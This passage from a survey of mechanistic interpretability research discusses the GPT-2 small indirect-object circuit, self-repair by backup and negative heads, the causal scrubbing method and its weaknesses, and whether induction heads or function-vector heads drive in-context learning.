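| 7.9 | S-inhibition | The subject's name and the position of S1 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | The same two, most of the time |
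| 0.1, 0.10 | Duplicate token | The subject's name |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Position of the repeated name |
| 2.2 | Previous token | The subject's name, most of the time |
| 4.11 | Previous token | The subject's name and its position relative to the other name |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Position of the name's last occurrence |
| 5.8 | Induction | The same, most of the time |
| 5.9 | Induction | Almost nothing |

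Later work kept the S-inhibition label but showed that the heads in this class are not all alike, since two of them pass on only position. It also described the position signal more precisely. For one output of head 7.3, the sentences that produced nearly the same output all mentioned the subject before the indirect object, though the names and the number of words before them varied. The head therefore passes on something like the order of the two names.

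Wang and colleagues had suspected that the position signal encodes the distance between S1 and S2. Huang and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because extra words at the start of a sentence move both mentions equally and leave the distance unchanged. Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave a more definite account in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which have a recognisable meaning. From the features active in the IOI circuit, Kissane and colleagues concluded that the position signal mostly depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and".

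### Three early heads

Huang and colleagues disagreed with the original labels for heads 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues had hypothesised that the duplicate token heads, including 0.1 and 0.10, copy the position of the earlier mention. Their direct evidence for these two heads was their attention patterns, but attending from "John" to an earlier "John" is equally compatible with copying the name. According to Huang and colleagues, heads 0.1 and 0.10 do copy the name.

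This finding and the earlier patching result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the patching experiment, changing only the repeated name in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect on the S-inhibition heads. Huang and colleagues measured what an output contains, and later components may not use all of that information. But if the later heads make little use of the name, it is no longer clear what heads 0.1 and 0.10 contribute to the circuit.

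Wang and colleagues labelled head 5.9 "fuzzy", and on random tokens it shows only a very weak induction pattern. Huang and colleagues found that its output hardly changes between IOI sentences, though it may reflect the template. They suggest that the head might respond to the IOI pattern of two names, one of which appears twice. Their method would miss this because nearly all the sentences they generated have that pattern, so the head's output would hardly vary with it. Testing the idea would require a generator trained on ordinary text.

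### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the three name movers and noting which heads then began to push the output towards the right name. This was the first known example of self-repair. The word "backup" suggests that these heads are spares that switch on after a failure.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributes to this effect. For each head c they recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal, x, and after it, y. The head's share of the repair is

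share = (y − x of head c) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

A head can contribute to the repair without helping the right answer. If a head lowers the logit difference by 2 before the name movers are removed and by only 0.5 afterwards, it adds 1.5 to the repair. The two negative name movers together account for 39% of the total in this way. Without the name movers, the network predicts "Mary" less strongly, so copy suppression has less to suppress, and nothing takes over the name movers' work in this part of the repair.

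Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Removing the name movers lets them attend to it more, and they copy what they attend to. McDougall and colleagues tried to identify the signal they respond to by testing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". Removing that part from what the later heads read made little difference to most backup heads, so these must respond to something else in the output, which remains unidentified.

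The backup heads also differ in which names they carry. According to Huang and colleagues, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 carry the indirect object's name, as name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 usually carry both names, and 9.7 carries the subject's. Wang and colleagues had already noticed this variation, and the label "backup" describes when the heads matter rather than one operation they all perform.

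The researchers behind *Every Ablation Is a Dose* questioned whether these heads switch on at all. An ablation compares only two states, intact and removed, so it can't show what happens in between. They instead varied the strength of the name movers' signal in steps. Each prompt had a partner with the two names exchanged. For heads 9.6 and 9.9, they set the activation to values on the line between its values on the two prompts. They call the position on this line the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the activation is the original one, at λ = 0 it is halfway and favours neither name, and at λ = −1 it is the partner's. At each dose they measured E, the drop in the preference for the right name when they also replaced a later head's output by its output on the partner prompt. Their claim is that

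E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for each head. If a head switched on only after a failure, E would stay flat while the signal weakened and then rise. A straight line with a negative γ means that the head responds in proportion to the signal at every strength, including full strength.

Across 300 pairs of prompts, the intervention could reach ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven responded linearly, all with negative γ. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It received the name movers' signal largely through 10.7, and when the researchers also held 10.7 fixed, its response became linear.

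They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact network. For the negative heads, this agrees with copy suppression, which operates whether or not anything is broken. For the backup heads, the measurement does not fully support the conclusion. A negative γ means only that a head's contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens. A head that added nothing in the intact network, and steadily more as the signal weakened, would also have a negative γ and could fairly be called a backup. The lines are evidence against a mechanism that switches on only after a failure, but the heads may still take over some of the name movers' function.

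The fits are also somewhat fragile. The measurement at λ = 1 has more than a third of the weight. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer pass, and S-inhibition head 8.10 passes even though the intervention cannot reach it, since it comes before the name movers. The researchers also tested the lines on doses left out of the fit. Because these lay between the fitted doses, the results show that the response is smooth but cannot establish that it is straight.

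Whichever account is right, the effect of removing the name movers understates their contribution, because the negative heads then suppress less and the backup heads copy more. The size of the intervention also differs from prompt to prompt. On the researchers' scale, ordinary mean ablation was near λ = 0 on average, but for head 9.6 it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of the pairs.

### Prompts the algorithm should not be able to handle

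If both names occur twice, the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues had already tested such prompts, and the network still ranked the right name above the wrong one in more than three quarters of them, which suggested that it does better than the algorithm.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) studied prompt variants of this kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that the circuit still works on variants where the algorithm should fail. On these variants, GPT-2 small reuses all the circuit's heads, with some additional connections feeding into them. So the list of heads generalised better than the description of what they compute. One plausible reason is that the heads raise and lower the names' scores by different amounts, so their combined effect can still favour one name when both are repeated, whereas a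 rule that deletes repeated names could not choose between them.

Details that the algorithm ignores can also affect the model's output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a test of GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts in which one person gives one of eight objects to another. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 prompts about the other seven objects. A prompt counted as a failure whenever the first word of the continuation was not the right name, so some failures may be harmless continuations such as "gave the keys to the owner". The results show that the choice of object changes the network's continuation, but not that the circuit picked the wrong person.

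The researchers also tried to explain the failures with a sparse autoencoder, which nearly led them to a misleading label. The feature that best separated failures from successes had an automatically generated description about cryptographic keys, suggesting that the network confuses house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts the circuit. But removing the feature did not restore the right answers, and accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five sets of random prompts, the "keys" prompts failed at least 75% of the time in every set, but this feature ranked first in only one.

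### What the lasting labels have in common

Part of the evidence for the name-mover and negative-head labels comes from the heads' weights, so it does not depend on IOI sentences. It established what the heads write when they attend to a given token. Later researchers extended the label for head 10.7 to more tokens and the label for the name movers to more relations, but did not have to withdraw the original finding.

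The claims that researchers had to revise went beyond their evidence. For heads 0.1 and 0.10, Wang and colleagues inferred what the heads copy from where they attend. Checking the attention pattern on more inputs didn't help, since head 0.1 had also passed the test on random tokens. The names for the backup heads and head 5.9 were based on what changed when the researchers intervened on the network, but several different operations can produce the same change. The S-inhibition heads were named this way too, but "S-inhibition" means only that the heads turn attention away from the subject. That description has held up, and later findings about names and word order add details that the label doesn't specify.

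## Balanced parentheses and the causal scrubbing test

Unlike faithfulness scores, causal scrubbing can test whether heads do what researchers' names for them imply, because it also replaces activations inside the circuit and uses the names to decide which replacements should do no harm. Suppose a head's only job is to pass on whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Replacing its activation on one string with equal counts with its activation on another such string should then leave the network's answers intact. If the swap makes the answers worse, the head does something else, or something more.

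*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method and applied it to induction heads in a small language model and to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already studied the parentheses network by other means and wanted to check their explanation of how it works.

### What a hypothesis consists of

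To run the test, researchers have to write their explanation as three objects:

- G, a graph of the network's calculations, with an arrow wherever one result feeds into another. Its last node is usually the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is.
- I, the interpretation, a smaller graph in which each node computes a feature of the input that people can understand, such as "are the counts equal?".
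- c, a map that pairs each node of I with a node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the paired nodes.

The map only pairs nodes and does not specify how an activation encodes a feature, so researchers can test whether a head represents "equal counts" before they know what that looks like in the head's output. Any part of G that the map leaves out counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

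Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate this in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, with a network that takes three numbers. Under their hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, component B represents whether the second is, and component D represents whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then give interchangeable activations at A and D, because both first numbers are greater than 3. Their activations at B need not be interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

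### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits, in the same run:

1. Choose a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. Start at the output and list the components that feed into it.
3. For each component that has a feature in the hypothesis, choose at random an input that has the same value of that feature as the reference input.
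4. For the components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, choose one input completely at random and use their activations on it.
5. Move back to each component from step 3 and repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds into it. The features now have to match the input just chosen for that component, not the reference input. Continue until every route has reached the network's input.
6. Compute the network's output from all these chosen inputs and measure the loss against the label of the reference input.
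7. Repeat many times and average the losses.

In the example, suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes, at least one is greater than 3". For D, the algorithm might choose (1, 9, 2), which has the same answer. Working back from D, it then chooses an input for A whose first number is at most 3, like the 1 in (1, 9, 2). This might be (2, 4, 8). For B, it chooses an input whose second number is greater than 3, like the 9, which might be (0, 7, 1). C gets a random input. If the hypothesis is right, A outputs "no", B outputs "yes", and D still outputs "yes". If B actually checks whether the second number is greater than 8, it outputs "no" for the 7, D outputs "no", and the loss goes up.

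The reference input supplies only the label, and the network never runs on it. Only the chain of features in the hypothesis connects the run to the right answer.

Redwood Research prefers to resample the activations of irrelevant components rather than use zero or mean ablation, because the network may depend on those activations varying as they normally do, even if they carry no relevant information about the particular input.

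### Loss recovered

The score compares the scrubbed network with two extremes:

loss recovered = (L shuffled − L scrubbed) / (L shuffled − L original)

L original is the loss of the untouched network. L scrubbed is the average loss from step 7. L shuffled is the loss when the network's answers are scored against labels from other, randomly chosen inputs. If L original is 0.2, L shuffled is 4.2 and L scrubbed is 1.0, the score is (4.2 − 1.0) / (4.2 − 0.2), or 80%.

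A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means the hypothesis did no better than one with no information about how inputs relate to outputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues describe it as an aid for comparing losses that is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### The network and its proposed algorithm

The parentheses network has three layers with two attention heads each. Unlike GPT-2's heads, these can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The network reads strings of up to 40 parentheses that follow a start token, and its answer comes from the residual stream at the start token, position 0. On randomly generated strings, about 26% of them balanced, it is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003. The researchers used only these strings, not the harder ones in its training data, on which it does worse.

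A string of parentheses is balanced if it has as many "(" as ")" and never closes more parentheses than it has opened, reading from the left. The string "())(" meets the first condition but fails the second at its third character.

According to the researchers, the network checks the second condition from the right. Let p(i) be the share of opening parentheses among the characters from position i to the end. The string is balanced if p(1) = 0.5, which they call the count test, and p(i) ≤ 0.5 at every position, which they call the horizon test. For "())(" the values of p are 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, so the horizon test fails at the last position.

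They proposed the following division of labour, again writing 2.1 for head 1 in layer 2:

- Head 0.0 computes p(i) at every position. It attends about equally to that position and all later ones, and it copies one vector for "(" and almost exactly the opposite vector for ")". Its output therefore moves along a line as the share of opening parentheses changes.
- The MLP layers in layers 0 and 1 turn these shares into yes-or-no results.
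- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0.
- Head 2.1 collects the results of the horizon test from all positions.

### Scores and refinements

The researchers began with a claim about only the last three heads and then added detail. Each score comes from 2,000 scrubbed runs.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
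| Answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0: count test. Head 2.1: horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3. As 2, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 and the token at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 4. As 2, and head 2.1 reads a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
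| 5. As 4, with a corrected version of p(i) | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 6. Detailed accounts of all three heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Hypothesis 1 was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0. Strings like ")(()" have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but both heads treat them as unbalanced because they start with a closing parenthesis. When the reference string was balanced, hypothesis 1 allowed causal scrubbing to insert the heads' activations from such strings, and the network then gave the wrong answer. Adding the first-character check to the hypothesis reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

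The researchers point out that the 88% figure alone would not have alerted them to this mistake. Most strings that pass the count test also start with "(", and when a claimed feature nearly always agrees with the real one, the algorithm's activation swaps reduce performance only slightly. The researchers noticed the mistake by plotting how strongly each head pushed the network towards "balanced" on different kinds of string.

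Hypothesis 3 traces heads 1.0 and 2.0 one step further back, to the output of head 0.0 at position 1. To check that head 0.0 matters along these routes, the researchers replaced its output there with its output on a random string, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. They consider this drop significant, but it also means that the hypothesis would have scored 84% without any correct claim about head 0.0 on these routes, so most of the 88% comes from the rest of the hypothesis.

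They then split head 0.0's output into the part that the straight-line formula predicts from p and a remainder, and treated the remainder as irrelevant. The score stayed at 88%. This supports the claim about how the head writes the share, but adds no evidence that the head computes the right share on each string, because errors in the share would already have lowered the score for hypothesis 3.

Hypothesis 4 faces a harder test. Head 2.1 has to signal "unbalanced" if it finds a failure anywhere, and the algorithm now chooses a separate string for each of up to 40 positions. If each inserted activation had a 2% chance of falsely indicating a failure, a string of 40 would have at least one false failure in about 55% of runs. The scrubbed network did classify strings as unbalanced far too often, and its loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

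Some of the false alarms came from a mistake about head 0.0, which also attends a little to earlier positions. The researchers replaced p(i) with

p adjusted = b × (share of "(" before i) + (1 − b) × (share of "(" from i on)

where b is the attention that the head gives to earlier positions. This raised the score from 77% to 84%. On any string with equal counts, the original and adjusted horizon tests agree at every position, so an algorithm that uses either one classifies every string correctly. Checking the algorithm's answers could never have distinguished them. The swaps could, because they depend on which strings each version treats as alike.

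Combining the detailed accounts lowered the score to 72%, a drop about equal to the sum of the drops from the separate accounts. The hypothesis still leaves out at least one route. Head 2.0 pushes towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test, although under the hypothesis it has no information about that test. The researchers have some early evidence that head 1.1 detects some of these failures and passes that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it.

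### How good is 72%?

A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573 and, by the same formula, would recover 87% of the loss. The full hypothesis does worse, with a loss of 1.22, and hypotheses 1 and 3 do only slightly better or about as well.

The researchers acknowledged this after publication and regretted leaving the comparison out. They argued that the score was still meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. They expected the network to do much better than the constant guess once its confidence was rescaled, but did not report trying this. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", which supports their argument. The colleague who had written the software for the experiments replied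 that, without extensive justification, nobody else should be expected to care about a score worse than a constant guess.

One of the method's developers later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" means. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored about 95%, but he did not know whether explanations with the lower scores were "mostly right" or "so incomplete as to be useless". He suggested also judging explanations by what they make possible, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, and the group gave up interpretability research a few months later.

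### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Another group of researchers tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose exact workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored hypotheses for all 24 possible orders. The correct order had a loss of zero, as did the order that swapped only the first two digits, which leaves the intermediate sums unchanged. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses. A good test should do this, but the researchers also constructed wrong hypotheses that got perfect scores.

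Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a wrong hypothesis when errors cancel. In one of their examples, the inputs are four numbers, of which the last is always 1 or −1, and the label is their sum. The program adds all four correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its average error is 2. The hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake and makes the error 0. A quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4. The other half of the time the number stays the same, and the error is 2. The average error is still 2, so the wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

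Comparing the losses on each input, instead of their averages, would expose this. Chan and colleagues preferred averages because part of a network's behaviour can be noise, and comparing full behaviour would require explaining that noise too. A critic objected that what looks like noise on one dataset may be a rule that matters on another. An effect that never changes the average may not need explaining if researchers want to know why a network does well on average, but they cannot safely ignore it if they want to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

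The researchers made a hypothesis about the parentheses network more detailed by dividing what head 2.1 reads at each position into several terms and letting the algorithm choose a separate string for each. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so its score should fall, but it rose from 77% to 84% because terms from other strings diluted the stray signals that had caused false alarms. The researchers did not accept this as a real improvement. They proposed adding an adversary who may require terms to come from the same string wherever the hypothesis permits it, which in this case would bring the score back to 77%.

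A hypothesis can also be too coarse to fail the test. The claim that the whole network represents whether the string is balanced scores 100%, because it only permits swaps between strings with the same answer. A hypothesis in which every node stores its entire input permits no swaps, so it always passes. Researchers can also rewrite G as any graph that gives the same outputs, even a lookup table. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach".

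If a network sorts a list, a hypothesis with a single node for "sort" passes the test whichever sorting method the network uses. One of the test's developers replied that a hypothesis with a separate node for each step of a particular method would fail if the network sorted another way. The added detail helps only if researchers match the new nodes to the right parts of the network.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than that an activation represents a feature. It tests whether activations from inputs that share the feature are interchangeable. For example, the hidden unit that holds 2a + b does not hold a XOR b, which a later stage computes from it. Under the hypothesis that the unit already holds a XOR b, its activations on (1,0) and (0,1), which are 2 and 1, are interchangeable. The later stage turns both into 1, so the wrong hypothesis passes with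 no loss.

A score also applies only to the dataset used to compute it. One of the known programs checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, but under the hypothesis it checks whether x is greater than y. For the digits 1 to 9 the two checks always agree, so the hypothesis scores perfectly, but they disagree for x = 2 and y = −1. If no other input in the dataset shares a claimed feature with the reference input, there is nothing to swap in, and the claim is not tested.

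### The cost of separate paths

In step 5, a component that feeds into several others may need a different input for each. Head 0.0, for example, feeds into heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The algorithm therefore treats the network as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every route that passes through it. This lets researchers test claims such as "head 0.0 matters to head 2.0 but not to head 2.1".

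The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. If a hypothesis gave a role to every head in GPT-2 small, a signal could pass through one of 12 heads or none in each of 12 layers, giving 13 to the power of 12, or about 23 trillion, routes without counting the MLP layers. The compute required depends on how much the hypothesis covers, because the algorithm does not split up components treated as irrelevant. The developers confirmed that the worst case is exponential and had tried several times to reduce the compute. Sampling only some of the routes would require less, but it is unclear how strict the test would remain.

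Automated circuit discovery, a later method partly inspired by causal scrubbing, avoids the routes by addressing a simpler question. It needs only a dataset and a measure of the behaviour. It goes through the connections between components, replaces what passes along each with its value on another input, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form a circuit without functional labels. On the parentheses network, this method could show that heads 1.0 and 2.0 matter to the output. It could not distinguish hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 2, since they keep the same connections and differ only in what the heads are supposed to compute. The circuit it finds can be a starting point for a hypothesis that causal scrubbing then tests.

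### How strict the test is

Two related tests accept some hypotheses that causal scrubbing rejects and reject some that it accepts. One is the interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the network and in the proposed algorithm and compares the results. The other checks local consistency, using a learned translation from activations to the features in the hypothesis. For each step separately, it compares the translated next activation with what the hypothesis predicts from the translated inputs.

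Causal scrubbing is stricter than both in one respect, because it treats routes through the network separately and so can mix more inputs in a single run. It is looser in another, because it only makes swaps that leave every feature in the hypothesis unchanged. An interchange intervention can also change a feature and check whether the output changes as predicted, so it can reject the hypothesis that every node stores its entire input.

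Suppose a network computes its answer twice in parallel and averages the results, and a hypothesis describes only one of the copies. Because the hypothesis omits the other copy, causal scrubbing fills it with activations from random inputs, and the answers get worse. The local test will often accept the hypothesis, because the network does perform every step it describes. If a hypothesis instead includes an extra step that the network does not perform and that has no effect on the output, causal scrubbing accepts it because it measures only the output. The local test rejects it because no activation behaves as the step should.

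The tests also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the hypothesis describes the same simulation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test measures only a small error. Over a long simulation, the small errors grow until the final positions are completely different, and a test that compares only the outputs would score the hypothesis as entirely wrong.

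## Induction heads and the claim that they explain in-context learning

Redwood Research also ran causal scrubbing on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is A, an induction head raises the score of B. Researchers first described induction heads as copiers, but some in the indirect-object circuit instead pass on where a name last occurred.

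The name "induction head" has come to cover three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The attention pattern: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.
- The two-head mechanism: a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, and the induction head uses this record to find the right place and copy from it.
- The in-context learning claim: induction heads are the main reason that language models can learn from their prompts, which means using earlier text to predict better or to do a new task without any change to the weights.

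A head could show the attention pattern without using the mechanism. Even if the mechanism exists in every language model, most in-context learning could depend on other heads.

### How two heads complete "A B ... A"

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* explains the mechanism with a passage that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley". Here A is "urs" and B is "ley".

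1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends one position back and copies A into the residual stream at B. That position now holds B together with the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in the next layer forms its query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at B therefore matches the query, and the head attends to B.
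4. The head copies the token at B, which raises the logit of "ley".

The mechanism needs two layers because a first-layer head can use only each token's own vector and position. Its key at B would contain nothing about A, so a query for A could find the earlier A but not the B after it.

Researchers usually test for the attention pattern with a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A high score doesn't show how the head found that position. A head that received the location of the current token's earlier occurrence and attended one place to the right would score just as well.

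### Scrubbing the simple account

Redwood Research tested the mechanism in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The researchers picked heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head, based on their attention patterns. They used ordinary web text, but scored only the predictions that followed tokens on a chosen list. After these tokens, repetition in the text tends to be a better guide to the next token than general word-pair frequencies.

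The network's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the researchers replaced the two induction heads' outputs with their outputs on another text, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap of 0.053 it closed:

loss recovered = (0.213 − L scrubbed) / 0.053

A score of 0% here means that the two heads contribute nothing useful while the rest of the network works normally, so these percentages can't be compared with those for the parentheses network.

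In the simple account, each of the induction heads' three inputs has a single source. The queries come from the current token, the keys from the previous-token head, and the values from the token being copied. The researchers tested each claim by replacing everything else that feeds into that input with activations from the other text. They then tested all three claims together and refined the account.

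| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. First-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
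| 4. As 2, but for the queries, heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with a rule for where head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. We would expect this if the heads need all three inputs to be right at once. It also shows how moderately good claims about the parts can combine into a poor account of the whole.

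The queries were the weakest part of the simple account. Hypothesis 1 accounts for first-layer heads often attending partly to their own position, which predictably changes a token's vector before it reaches the induction heads. Hypothesis 2 allows the induction heads to match more than one token. In the Dursley passage, both "D" and "urs" match, and a longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating.

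The researchers found the next correction by looking at heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, which attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a text, for example, head 0.2 also attends to all the earlier occurrences. Swapping in an attention pattern from another text destroys this behaviour. Hypothesis 3 leaves these heads alone, which raises the score but explains less about what they do. Hypothesis 4 is the more specific claim that attending to several copies of a token should have the same effect as attending only to the current one, because all copies have the same vector in the first layer. The queries still scored 97% under this hypothesis.

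Hypothesis 5 adds that head 0.0 behaves differently at certain tokens, such as full stops, and after others, such as "a" and "an". The rule raised the score, but the researchers say it is clearly somewhat wrong.

The simple account therefore identified a real route through the network but left out much of what determines where the heads attend. Redwood Research had asked several of the researchers who popularised the account to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

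Even the 89% is limited evidence for the mechanism. In these experiments, the researchers hypothesized which information reaches the induction heads and by which route, and treated the rest as irrelevant. They did not assign a human-readable feature to any component. The scores support the claim that previous tokens reach the keys through head 0.0, but don't directly test whether the induction heads match and copy. The evidence for those operations is the attention pattern and the drop in performance when the heads' outputs are replaced. The scores also fall when the researchers include predictions after all tokens, not just those on the list.

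### What "in-context learning" first measured

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave several lines of evidence for the broader claim that induction heads might be the source of most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for larger models with MLP layers.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, because a network that uses context well should predict the later token better. Later researchers call this measure the token-loss difference. In small models, the difference grew at about the same time in training as induction heads formed, and removing the heads reduced it.

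The measure can also rise when a network gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises the losses to 3.6 and 3.0, both predictions are worse but the difference is now 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw this when they ablated most heads other than induction heads. They suggested that a network can predict some tokens either from general statistics or from context, so context helps more when the ablation damages the general statistics.

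In an attention-only model, any information from earlier tokens has to pass through attention heads. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that in two-layer models of this kind, the only serious alternatives to induction heads are heads that copy earlier tokens. MLP layers make this kind of argument much harder, partly because an MLP layer might work fairly well with the output of either of two heads.

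The timing evidence has become more detailed since then. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced the attention in three Pythia models with the average attention between each pair of token types. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged. The losses with and without the replacement began to diverge around the time induction heads appeared, so this is roughly when the models started to depend on how attention responds to a particular text. The paper does not propose a theory of what the models then compute.

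Induction heads in the same network can also form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that one of two induction heads in a two-layer model developed several thousand training steps after the other. A single jump in performance therefore need not correspond to the formation of all the induction heads in a network.

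### Function-vector heads

Most people now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives examples of a task and the model performs the task on a new case. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", the right answer is "Rome", which the model cannot produce by literal copying because the word does not occur earlier in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads. A function vector is a vector that stands for a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a network's activations can make the network do the task without useful examples in the prompt. To find the heads that carry such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an FV score:

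1. Average the head's output over prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task.
2. Take similar prompts and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Insert the average output into the network's run on the shuffled prompts, and measure how much this raises the score of the right answer.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* covers 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In each model, it compares the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The overlap figures are weak evidence in the smallest models, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head. In models with 1,024 heads,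 each set contains about 20 heads.

The two scores are nevertheless correlated. Function vector (FV) heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by FV score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove some FV heads too.

To separate the effects of induction heads and FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, ranked by induction score or FV score. They then repeated the ablations with "exclusion", sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed FV heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the FV heads, with 100 prompts per task.

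Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing FV heads reduced it the most, and the gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads grew with model size. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. In Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

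The results were different for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank as the models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no significantly greater effect than removing random heads. So the study disagrees with Olsson and colleagues partly because the two measured different abilities and called both "in-context learning".

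This is strong evidence against induction heads as the main source of few-shot learning in the larger models, with two qualifications. The exclusion step leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, so it cannot show which property makes those heads useful. The comparison also favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their effect on few-shot tasks but identified induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Testing on new tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

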